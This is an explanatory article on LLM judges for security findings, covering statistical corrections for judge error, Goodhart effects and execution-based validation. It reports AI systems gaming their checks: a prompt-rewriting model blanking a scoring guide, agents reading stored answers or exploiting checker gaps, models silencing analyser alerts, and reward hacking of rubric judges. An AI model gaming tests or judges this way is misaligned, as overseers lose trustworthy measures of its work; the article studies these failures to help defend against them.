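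Disagreement between judges helps show which labels to check, even when their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where the judges were unanimous but only 63.1% of the others. In the worked example, two judges with an error correlation of 0.6 would disagree on about 72 of the 1,000 findings. People could review those in 18 hours, although they would still miss the errors both judges made.

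The checker usually needs different evidence from the maker's to catch errors they share. In the Java example from the OWASP Benchmark, the explanation was in another file, so a second model reading only the first file could easily have repeated the mistake. The Copy Fail graders had extra evidence, but it was wrong. Comparing the patches with the corrected kernel code exposed 248 errors, more than ten times as many as the two models had caught.

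## Correcting counts made from imperfect labels

A team can rarely compare every finding with better evidence, as the researchers did with the kernel patches. But if it only needs to know how many findings are real, not which ones, it can check a small sample and use the results to correct the judge's count.

In the worked example, the judge accepted 140 of 1,000 findings, so a paper that used its raw count would report 14% as real when the true figure is 5%. Judging more findings wouldn't help, because the judge would accept about 14% of any larger queue with the same mix. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw share is too high when the true share is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Both rates are 10%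 for this judge, so the threshold is 50%, and the raw share is too high in any queue that consists mostly of false alarms.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

With *s* again standing for the judge's sensitivity, *f* for its false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of all findings that it accepts is

*a* = *s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*).

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *a* − *f* = (*s* − *f*) × *b*, and therefore

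*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the worked example, it gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The judge would accept 10% of the queue even if nothing in it were real, so only the four percentage points above that level are evidence of real findings.

This makes the result very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The table shows the estimate for the same 14% accepted share when the team assumes different rates.

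| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated share of real findings |
|---|---|
| 8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 12% | 2.6% |
| 14% | 0% |

If the assumed false-positive rate is above 14%, the estimate is negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% only raises the estimate from 5% to 5.7%. At a base rate of 5%, a small error in the false-positive rate moves the estimate 19 times as far as an equal error in the sensitivity, because there are 19 unreal findings for every real one. People would have to label about 860 unreal findings to know the false-positive rate to within two percentage points.

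The correction can also reverse a comparison between two tools. Suppose the judge accepts 16% of a second tool's findings, but has a false-positive rate of 13% on them because they look more convincing than the first tool's. The second tool seems better before the correction, but only 3.9% of its findings are real.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's two error rates. It counts "real" as 1 and "not real" as 0, averages the judge's labels over all findings, and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label in an audit sample.

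Suppose people label another 100 findings, drawn at random from the same source, and find that five are real. The judge misses one of these and raises 10 false alarms. The human label minus the judge's label is −1 for 10 findings, +1 for one and 0 for the other 89, an average of −9 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's estimate of 14% gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

The correction works whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes, but the judge must not have been fitted to the audited findings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow when analysts use the same data to train a model and to correct it. A team that rewrites the judge's prompt until it does well on the 100 audited findings needs to audit new findings for the correction.

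The estimate is correct on average, but it is less precise than the human labels alone. For a judge that mislabels a share *d* of the *m* audited findings and labels *n* others, the variance is

*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (*d* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*m*.

The variance here is 0.14 × 0.86/1,000 + (0.11 − 0.09²)/100, or 0.00114, which gives a 95% margin of 6.6 percentage points. If the team ignored the judge and reported only that five of the 100 audited findings were real, the margin would be 4.3 points.

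The judge makes the estimate worse because its mistakes are more common than real findings. The audit sample is used to estimate an average that depends on 11 mislabelled findings instead of five real ones. If half of the findings were real, the same judge would reduce the margin of error from 9.8 points to 6.9.

### Giving the judge less weight

*PPI++* (2023) repairs this by adding a weight *w* that controls how much the judge contributes:

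estimate = human average on the audit sample + *w* × (judge's average on all findings − judge's average on the audit sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's labels. In between, the labels help show whether the audit sample was typical of the queue. If the judge had accepted 18% of the audited findings but only 14% of the queue, the sample would probably contain too many real findings. A weight of 0.25 would then lower the human estimate by a quarter of the difference, or one percentage point.

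In the example, the best weight is about 0.25, which reduces the margin to 3.9 points. Without the judge, people would have to label about 121 findings to get the same margin, so the judge saves them roughly five hours at 15 minutes per finding. Having the judge label a million more findings would reduce the margin only to 3.8 points, because the small audit sample is the main source of uncertainty.

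*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays correct on average for any weight fixed in advance, and that a suitable weight makes the estimate's variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In practice, the team has to estimate the weight from the audit sample, and a sample with only five real findings can give a poor weight.

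A single weight may also hide large differences between findings. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that predictions are rarely equally good in all cases, and that adding more of them can make an estimate worse. A judge that labels SQL injections well but dismisses most weak hashing flaws might need a high weight for SQL injections and almost none for weak hashing.

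### How many human labels a correction needs

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimally weighted method is the most precise of these corrections in large samples. Plain prediction-powered inference comes next, and Rogan-Gladen is last unless the judge is perfect. The table applies the paper's formulas to a queue much larger than the worked example's, with the same base rate and error rates. It shows how many randomly chosen findings people would have to label for a margin of two points.

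| Method | Human labels | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 340 | 85 hours |
| Human labels alone | 460 | 115 hours |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 880 | 220 hours |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1,350 | 338 hours |

A team can calculate how many labels it needs before it starts labelling, using rough error rates from a pilot. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software. When the judge's labels carry no information, the formulas give the same sample size as an ordinary survey. Lee and colleagues give a smaller number, about 200 labels for a Rogan-Gladen interval less than 10 points wide. But in their example the judge accepts 30% of the items and has a false-positive rate of 30%, so the estimate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off, which narrows it.

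Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge three match-ups of 414 to 494 comparisons each, then used 10% of the human choices to correct the results. The weighted method's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and match-up, intervals based on uncorrected labels never contained the true win rate.

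The results leave out an important comparison with the interval from the human choices alone. By the usual formula, those 41 to 49 choices would give an interval at most 26 points wide, so using the judges seems to have saved no human labels. This is plausible because half of the combinations were only slightly better than guessing.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with using human labels alone. Eight models judged each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The correction would have needed fewer human labels in only six pairs, and in none on a similar test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its judgments would have taken four times as many human labels as using human labels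 alone. GPT-5.5 was right on 81% of the questions, so a judge that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate as Claude.

These results count against Rogan-Gladen but not against judges in general, because the weighted method can give a weak judge little influence. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the audit sample comes from a different queue. Suppose a team audited an earlier queue in which 24% of the findings were real, and the judge's two error rates have stayed the same. Rogan-Gladen still gives 5% for the new queue. Plain prediction-powered inference gives 8.8%, because the judge overcounted by only 5.2 points in the earlier queue. The weighted version gives about 14%, because it relies more on the old human labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. However, error rates often change with the project and the type of flaw, and Rogan-Gladen also fails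 when they do.

Teams with few labels can also rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the base rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges suggested by the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. Using separate ranges for items on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%. However, wrong ranges cause a bias that more data won't remove. If the team in the worked example fixed the false-positive rate at 12%, each additional judged finding would move the estimate towards 2.6%.

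These corrections assume a random audit sample, or one with known sampling rates. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. This method needed 32.5% fewer human labels to estimate how well a judge agrees with people, but that result doesn't cover correcting a count.

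### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Latent-class methods are meant to work without human labels. They treat the true label as unknown and estimate the base rate and error rates that best explain how several judges voted. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It can start from the majority vote, estimate each judge's error rates against it, and use those rates to calculate the probability that each finding is real. It then re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

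Three judges can provide enough information to measure their error rates without any known right answers. Their votes on a finding can form eight patterns, and because the shares of these patterns add up to 100%, they supply seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates. Two judges are too few because they supply only three numbers for five unknowns. The method must also assume that the judges are better than chance, since swapping "real" and "not real" throughout would explain the votes equally well.

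The calculation relies on the assumption that the judges err independently of one another, both on real findings and on false ones. If three judges make identical mistakes and all accept the same 140 findings, the best explanation under this assumption is that all 140 are real and the judges never err. Models' errors are often correlated, so their agreement can make them look far more accurate than they are.

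The same problem arises when one model judges each item several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts. On the part of the test split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, ten judgments provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

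A standard latent-class model assumes that the ten judgments are independent. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments, which generally requires at least five judgments per item. On the balanced part, the new intervals contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were 53 points wide on average and so not very informative.

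The new model did worse on a harder part of the test, where its intervals for the false-positive rate contained the true value in 12 of 21 settings. In seven of the settings, the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones, which no method can detect from the votes alone. Strong correlation remained a problem even in simulations with a competent judge. With a correlation of 0.75 and ten judgments per item, the model underestimated a total error rate of 25 points by about 10 points.

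Adding a few human labels helped much more. In the 35 settings where the judge was better than chance, human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated base rate from 12.2 points to 2.7. This result is somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to match the true mix of correct and incorrect answers. They recommend prediction-powered inference or a related method when a team can label a random sample and only needs a total, because it makes fewer assumptions.

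### Errors in the human labels

The corrections based on an audit sample treat the human labels as true. Suppose the reviewers label 90% of real findings and 5% of false ones as real. In the worked example, they would then label 9.3% of all findings as real, and prediction-powered inference would estimate that figure instead of the true 5%. A larger audit sample would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

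Choi and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct the reviewers' labels. With the reviewers' error rates, it gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%. The team would have to estimate those rates from findings whose status someone has established more reliably, which adds uncertainty. To correct the judge's measured error rates too, the team must assume that the judge and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. That assumption is probably false if the reviewers have read the judge's explanation.

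Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add an expert who decides the labels for only some of the audited items. In their simulations, two people label about 10% of 50,000 items, and the expert reviews up to a quarter of the items they label. The expert can focus on items where the two disagree but must also review some where they agree.

In the simulation that Chew and Williams call realistic, 42.6% of the items were positive. A correction using the two people's majority label had a typical error of 1.6 percentage points, but its 95% intervals contained the true share only 57% of the time. Using the expert's labels instead left the typical error about the same, at 1.7 points, but the intervals then contained the true share 95% of the time.

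The expert's labels mattered far more when Chew and Williams estimated how labels varied with another characteristic of the items. Corrections based on the majority label were badly biased, and their intervals never contained the right value. Comparing flaw rates in human-written and AI-written code in a security study requires this kind of estimate.

This method still takes the expert's standard as correct. The two engineers often disagreed on the RiskyPy programs, so a corrected count for those programs would depend on which engineer the researchers chose as the expert.

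### A total does not identify the real findings

In the worked example, a good correction shows that about 50 of the 1,000 findings are real, but not which 45 of the 140 accepted findings and which five of the 860 rejected ones they are. Without further evidence, each accepted finding still has a 32% chance of being real and each rejected one a 0.6% chance, the same as before the correction.

Latent-class methods give each finding its own probability, but extra human labels improve the estimated total more than they improve these probabilities. Zhang and Martinez measured how often a correct answer received a higher probability than an incorrect one. In the 35 settings with a better-than-chance judge, this happened 81% of the time without human labels and 75% of the time with labels for 10% of the items. When a judge votes almost the same way on correct and incorrect answers, labeling other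 items adds little information about any given item.

A corrected share, reported with its interval, is therefore enough for a paper on how common a type of flaw is, but it doesn't help a maintainer who receives the 140 accepted findings as bug reports, because 95 of them are still false.

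## When the judge's approval becomes the target

A correction based on an old audit depends on the judge still erring at the rates measured in that audit. A team can change those rates by changing the judge's input, even if the judge itself stays the same.

Suppose the developers in the worked example want the judge to accept more findings. They try different wordings for the tool's explanations and keep the wording that gets the most findings accepted. The tool still proposes the same 1,000 findings, and the judge still accepts 45 of the 50 real ones. But the new explanations are more convincing, so the judge now accepts 30% of the false findings, up from 10%.

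| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Unreal findings accepted | 95 | 285 |
| Total accepted | 140 | 330 |
| Precision | 32% | 14% |
| Estimated share real, using the old error rates | 5% | 29% |
| True share real | 5% | 5% |

The developers see the number of accepted findings more than double. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't reveal the problem, because with the old error rates it gives (0.33 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 29%. Prediction-powered inference with the old audit sample gives 24%. Re-examining that audit won't turn up any errors, since it was accurate for the old explanations.

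Until a pipeline is tuned against the judge's labels, the judge's mistakes are only measurement error, however bad the judge is, and an audit sample can estimate that error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. For that to happen here, someone or something must select or change the outputs because of their labels. Tuning a pipeline against even a very good judge can therefore cause a Goodhart effect.

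### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, formulated the law for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975. In a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls how the government that took office in 1979 tried to control inflation by setting targets for £M3, a broad measure of the money supply. The policy relied on a statistical link between £M3 and national income, which the Bank had warned was too unreliable for this. In June 1980 alone, £M3 grew by nearly 5%, more than double the Bank's forecast. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s, but incomes did not surge with it. The targets may not have caused the link to break down, because the government had also lifted controls on banks and foreign exchange at about that time.

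The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. This wording is too sweeping, since some measures remain useful as targets for a long time. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is more helpful here because it separates four ways a measure can fail.

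Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever people pick the highest scores. A judge's score for a patch reflects the patch's quality plus some error, and the highest score probably includes an error in the patch's favor. The top-scoring patch is therefore still a good choice, but probably worse than its score suggests. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a patch that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average.

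In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high scores on a measure leads to cases unlike those on which people checked it. A team might validate its judge on one-paragraph bug reports, then tune the tool until it produces ten-page reports full of code excerpts. The judge's error rates on the short reports are then a poor guide to its error rates on the long ones.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to measure. Reports that name an exact line and a route for the attacker may be more likely to describe real flaws, because someone had to trace the flaw to write them. If developers instruct the tool to add these details to every report, the judge accepts more reports, but no more of the findings are real. This is probably what happened in the worked example.

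Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different goals, such as a bug hunter who earns money for every report the judge accepts. Such a person can deliberately manipulate the judge, and *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even leading models are vulnerable. Adversarial Goodhart doesn't require bad intentions. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A team that rewards an AI agent for the judge's approval creates a similar incentive.

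### Programs without alerts that are still insecure

In an experiment published in November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues measured the gap between a target and the real goal. They compared several ways of giving a model static analysis alerts as it writes Python programs. The target was the absence of alerts rather than a model's approval, but the mechanism is the same.

In a method called Steering, an analyser checks the model's code after each new line. When it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue. A method called Comment inserts the alert into the code as a comment instead. Two versions of an older method, FDSP, have the model repair a finished program several times and keep the result with the fewest alerts.

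Lunghi and colleagues ran these four methods with three models on RiskyPy's 73 tasks, which gave 12 comparisons with unguided programming. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were secure, according to a separate judge, rose significantly in only two. The results for Steering show how far apart the two measures can be:

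| Model | Works, no alerts | Works, judged secure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

Only the DeepSeek improvement in the last column is statistically significant, and neither decline is. The analyser may account for little of that gain, because asking the model to criticise and revise its own code without the analyser raised the share by almost as much (11.0 points, compared with 11.9 with the analyser).

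Ordinary measurement error explains part of the gap. Of the working programs that the analysers flagged at the start, the judge labelled 39% to 52% secure, so removing the alerts on those programs could not make them any safer.

Other alerts were "silenced", meaning the alert disappeared and the program worked, but the judge still labeled it insecure. Across the study's three benchmarks, Steering silenced 28 alerts and solved 64 with DeepSeek, silenced 20 and solved 15 with Qwen2.5-72B, and silenced nine and solved one with the smaller Qwen model. The judge labels the whole program, so an alert counts as silenced if the program has an unrelated flaw, even when the model properly fixed the flagged one. The silenced count is therefore an upper bound on hidden flaws, and the solved count is a lower bound on real fixes.

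The security results on RiskyPy also depend on a judge, GPT-5.1, which did not always agree with the two engineers. It could have missed some improvements, and 73 tasks are too few to detect small ones reliably, so "two out of 12" is not an exact count of the methods that worked. But none of the methods used this judge's verdicts to choose or revise code, so none directly selected for code that exploited its weaknesses. Scoring the programs with the same analysers that guided the methods would have been circular, as Lunghi and colleagues point out.

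The study's BaxBench results show that even a measure based on real attacks can improve for the wrong reason. BaxBench attacks running web applications, which must accept outside connections, but one analyser flags the network setting that allows them. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully attacked dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The model had changed the network setting in many of the applications, so neither attackers nor users could reach them. The share that both worked and withstood the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

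### Choosing the prompt with the best score

A team can overestimate a judge's accuracy by trying several prompts and keeping the one that agrees best with human labels. Suppose 20 prompts are each right on 80% of findings, and their errors are unrelated. On a sample of 50 findings, the best of the 20 will typically score about 90% by luck. Prompts for the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but the chosen prompt's score is still too high. The prompt itself is no worse than the others, so the harm comes from treating 90% as its accuracy when correcting for the judge's errors or reporting results in a paper.

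Automated searches can fail much more badly. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of using models to rewrite prompts for contract review and code-quality assessment. In one early prototype, a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to experts' ratings. The second model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, so the software gave every codebase a default rating of 3. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected that prompt as the best.

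Wahi also reports 80% agreement on the 15 code directories used for tuning but 51.9% on all 54. Overfitting probably explains some of the drop, but the source of the reference labels also changed, since engineers scored the 15 directories and a model scored the other 39.

### Keeping the output that passes

A pipeline may also let a model write patches until the judge accepts one. The number of attempts is then evidence about whether the accepted patch is correct.

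Suppose half of the bugs are easy, so that each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct patch, and the other half are hard, with a 1% chance. The judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. Easy bugs soon get an accepted patch, so a growing share of the remaining bugs are hard ones, for which nearly every patch is wrong.

| Attempt on which the judge first accepts | Chance that the patch is correct |
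|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 10% |

If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the pipeline should stop after three attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) similarly found that the best number of attempts is finite and low when the checker is imperfect, as model judges and unit tests are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed the pattern on mathematics problems, where human experts found a higher share of wrong answers among those that had passed the checker only after many attempts. Model judges that re-examined the same answers underestimated how often the checker had been wrong.

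To use this result, a team only needs to record the number of attempts for each accepted patch. A reviewer with little time should start with the patches that took the most attempts.

The pressure to win the judge's approval can be stronger when the model repeatedly revises the same output using the judge's score. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the score can then keep rising while the quality of the output falls, even if neither model is retrained.

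### Training a model on the judge's scores

Developers can also use a judge's labels or scores to train the model that produces the findings. Most early evidence about this comes from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. AI companies used them to train chatbots because asking people about every answer would have cost too much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model optimises such a score too hard. They needed a huge number of labels, so they used one large reward model in place of human preferences and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

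They tested two kinds of optimisation: reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher scores, and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α / 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reward models trained on more data allowed larger gains before the decline. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one did.

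The decline also rules out a purely regressional explanation under the usual assumptions about noise, because the gold score would then keep rising, only more slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that too much optimisation is merely useless if very large errors in the measure are rare enough, but can be harmful if they are more common. For a security judge, the dangerous errors would be rare kinds of worthless report that it rates as excellent, and a small audit would probably miss them.

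More recent work replaces the reward model with a language model that scores answers against written criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave such a judge a known weakness by adding a bonus to its normal score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tested four features on each of two collections of tasks.

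In six of the eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total score kept climbing while the normal score fell or levelled off. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover during training. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, so an audit at step 60 would have found nothing wrong in any of the runs.

The damage depended on what the bonus rewarded. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4. Wang and colleagues' normal score also comes from a language model, and they chose large, simple biases so that they could observe them. A real judge's weaknesses may be harder to exploit, but they are also harder to notice.

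### How much pressure a judge can take

The same experiments show that a judge can be a useful target for a while. Gao and colleagues' gold score rose before it fell, and in best-of-*n* sampling the fall can be very slow. If the score peaked at 100 sampled answers, their formula implies that the gains would vanish only at about five million, although they tested no more than 60,000. *Embedded Agency* offers the intuition that typical outputs stay within the range where the measure works, and only hard optimisation pushes them outside it.

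The safe amount of pressure depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Suppose each patch has a 5% chance of being correct, the judge accepts 90% of correct patches, and the pipeline keeps the first patch it accepts. If *a* is the share of all patches that the judge accepts, the chance of ending up with a correct one after at most *N* attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*).

| Attempts allowed | Judge accepts no wrong patches | Accepts 1% of them | Accepts 10% of them |
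|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 32% |

With five attempts, even the worst of these judges is almost as useful as the perfect one. With 100, the share of bugs fixed correctly under the worst judge reaches a ceiling of 32%, which is that judge's precision, and nearly all the other bugs get a wrong patch that the judge has approved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that the loss from wrong acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the false-positive rate. The calculation assumes a fixed false-positive rate. If the model learns from each rejection what the judge tends to approve, the rate rises and the ceiling falls.

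A little selection using a good judge's scores is therefore often worthwhile, as long as nobody treats the winning score as a measure of quality.

### Checks outside the loop

The most important safeguard is a check that isn't used to choose or revise the outputs. This check can be another model. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for programs that cheat on their tests, found that GPT-5 detected cheating almost perfectly on unambiguous problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. But those were short competition problems, and other researchers have had less success with larger codebases. A model used for this check should have different weaknesses from the judge, or outputs tuned to pass one may also pass the other. The check can also be an execution test, although a patch can be tuned to pass a weak test too.

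Wahi's system keeps some cases hidden from the models that rewrite the prompts, and warns its operators when results improve on the visible cases but not on the hidden ones. It also has simple mechanical checks that can reject a change even if the judge approves it. It includes test cases that no agent could pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. Wahi had seen agents get 100% by reading stored answers when their true score was 68%. But the system still relies on a model to review each change, and Wahi acknowledges that the other models may learn from repeated attempts what that reviewer approves.

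Hidden cases also become less reliable as a test the more they are reused. Each time a team picks the version that does best on them, it selects for luck on those cases, as in the example with 20 prompts.

Retraining the judge on the pipeline's latest outputs can remove weaknesses that the pipeline has learned to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer programs, describes a system that does this, but lists keeping a judge reliable under sustained pressure as an open problem. The retrained judge needs a new audit.

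A fresh audit would expose the problem in the worked example. Among 50 randomly chosen accepted findings, reviewers would find about seven real ones after the tuning, compared with 16 before. Correcting the total would also require a new random sample from the whole queue. With 100 new labels, prediction-powered inference would again give about 5% on average, but its margin of error would grow from 6.6 to 9.5 points because the judge now mislabels 29% of the findings instead of 10%.

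Auditing every small edit would take too long. A team can instead try many versions and audit only the one it intends to use, on findings that did not influence the choice. If that version fails and the team tunes the pipeline again, the next audit needs new findings.

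## Replacing the judge's opinion with a test

Teams have to keep auditing a judge because its labels are opinions. For many kinds of flaw, they can instead use an execution test, which asks the model for evidence that ordinary code can check. If a model claims that an attacker can read private files on a server, the team can put a random string in such a file and ask the model to retrieve it. A program then compares the model's answer with the original string, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the model's explanation is.

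In his 2025 Black Hat talk, Dolan-Gavitt explained why XBOW relies on such tests. Models that only said whether a vulnerability was real raised far too many false alarms, and letting them run commands didn't solve the problem. One agent made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. XBOW therefore lets the model look for flaws and build the evidence, but checks it with code that contains no AI.

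### One validation from claim to verdict

XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a suspected SQL injection in Z-Push, an open-source server that synchronises phones with mail accounts. An AI agent noticed unusual behaviour at login that resembled known attacks. This was still a guess, but a judge might have accepted it as a vulnerability.

The usual test for this kind of flaw uses the database's pause command. The agent must supply two web requests, one that should make the database wait one second and another that should make it wait five. Ordinary code sends both and measures the response times. If the database is running the attacker's commands, the second response should take about four seconds longer than the first. Comparing two requests rules out a page that is always slow, but a brief slowdown during the second request could still look like a flaw. For Z-Push, XBOW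 also sent harmless inputs for comparison and reported the flaw only after the delays proved consistent and repeatable.

The agent can adapt the attack to each application, for example by encoding it, while the timing code stays the same. A difference in the delays shows that an outsider can make the database run a command, but not what data the outsider could steal. If the delays don't differ, the application may still be vulnerable, because it may block the pause command but allow others.

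### Planted secrets and weaker checks

A planted secret is harder to fake than a delay because a model can't guess a long random string. XBOW puts secrets in files, databases and internal web servers that attackers shouldn't be able to reach. Its staff can also place them in other users' private profiles. With this setup, an agent found a way around the access rules of Redmine, a project-management program.

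Even a recovered secret doesn't always reveal a flaw in the code. When XBOW tested thousands of web applications, it had to change their default passwords first, because agents were collecting secrets by logging in as the administrator.

If the team can't plant anything on the target, it needs a weaker check. To test for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, XBOW opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message. The agent found that it could submit an address that was itself code, which produced the message without any flaw in the target. XBOW had forgotten to check the type of address. The agent had learned what the checking code would accept, as a pipeline can learn what a model judge will accept, but a programmer can close this kind of gap in the checking code with one more rule.

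Requiring stricter evidence also means missing more flaws. To prove that it can read any file on a server, an agent might supply either a request that returns the password file or a script that returns whichever file the checker names. The script is stronger proof, but Dolan-Gavitt warns that requiring it will exclude some real vulnerabilities.

### Whether newer models can validate their own findings

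Dolan-Gavitt said his judgement might change, because models from Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by checking their own work. XBOW has changed its practice only a little so far. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports the company's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it sometimes dismissed real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. XBOW concluded that it still needed separate validation.

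In *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (June 2026), Ciccone wrote that most of XBOW's checks were still deterministic, meaning that fixed code decides the result. For complex flaws in an application's business rules, XBOW compares the finding with a generated description of what attackers should not be able to do. XBOW sells validation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Models released since then may also do better.

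Other companies give newer models more of the work but still ask for proof. Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes a set-up in which Mythos proves a bug on a real system and a second copy of the model repeats the proof on clean machines. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, found Mythos Preview clearly better than models that report bugs whether or not the code has any, particularly because it could turn several flaws into a working proof. These examples suggest that models have become much better at producing evidence, but they don't show that a model's findings can be trusted without it.

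### A patch that stops the crash

The basic test of a patch is to run the exploit before and after applying it. *The History Is the Detector* adds a third step, which is to remove the patch and check that the exploit works again. If it does, the exploit is less likely to have stopped working for an unrelated reason. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but the researchers relied on output that the AI agent had copied down and did not rerun the tests themselves.

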